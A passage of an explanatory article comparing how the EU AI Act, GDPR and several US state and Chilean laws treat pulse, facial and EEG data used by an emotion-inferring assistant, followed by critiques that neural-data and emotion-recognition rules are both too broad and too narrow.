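| Law | Pulse | Face | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | If used to infer an emotion or intention | If used to infer an emotion or intention | If used to infer an emotion or intention |
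| GDPR | Yes, with extra protection if it reveals health | Yes, with extra protection if used to identify the owner | Yes, with extra protection if it reveals health |
| Colorado's biological data rules | Only if used for identification | Only if used for identification | Only if used for identification |
| California, Montana and Connecticut neural data rules | No | No | Yes |
| Illinois biometric law | No | Possibly | No |
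| Washington health data law | Probably | Possibly | Probably |
| Chile's constitution | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

In France, the owner could ask the company what it had inferred and object to the use of those inferences for marketing. The assistant would be legal, but the company would need a lawful reason to use the readings and probably explicit consent for the pulse and EEG readings.

In Montana, the company would need the owner's express consent to use the headband. If the owner refused, the company could try to reach the same conclusion from the watch and camera instead without breaking the neural data law. Those readings might be worse evidence, but the assistant could still act on them. In California, ordinary privacy law would help the owner a little, because it treats a company's conclusions about someone's preferences as personal information. The owner could ask to see the conclusion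 "wants a beach holiday".

If an employer in the EU used the same assistant on its staff, inferring their excitement would be illegal whichever sensor it used.

### Too broad and too narrow

Critics can reasonably object that these laws are both too broad and too narrow. Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* examines how lawmakers can set limits for neural data, which could in theory include anything that reveals mental activity. A definition that includes peripheral nerves might apply to a wristband that detects finger movements to control a game, even though its data reveals little about the player's thoughts, while a definition that covers only the brain excludes the sensors most people already wear.

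The European rules may also stop people from getting help they want. For example, an employer that gave autistic workers private distress alerts could break the ban unless the system qualified as a medical device. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* predicts that the Commission's smartwatch example will cause discussion in the wearables industry. Companies may well ask why a mood diary is classed as high-risk when only its owner can see it, but the Commission considers inferring emotions intrusive even in that case.

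The privacy group EPIC goes further in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, arguing that emotion recognition is fundamentally flawed and violates people's rights. If so, it is hard to justify banning it in offices while allowing it in shops. The imbalance of power at work partly justifies the difference, since customers can usually go elsewhere more easily than employees can, but this reasoning doesn't apply to someone whose only local supermarket uses the system.

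The Colorado Sun (2025) identifies another gap in the early state laws, which protect brain data but do not regulate the AI that analyses them. Banning specific uses would be more practical than regulating every inference about what a person wants. A rule that broad would apply to a bookshop that recommends a novel because of a customer's last purchase. A narrower law could forbid a hotel from raising its price because a guest seems eager, whether the evidence came from a headband, a watch or the guest's face.
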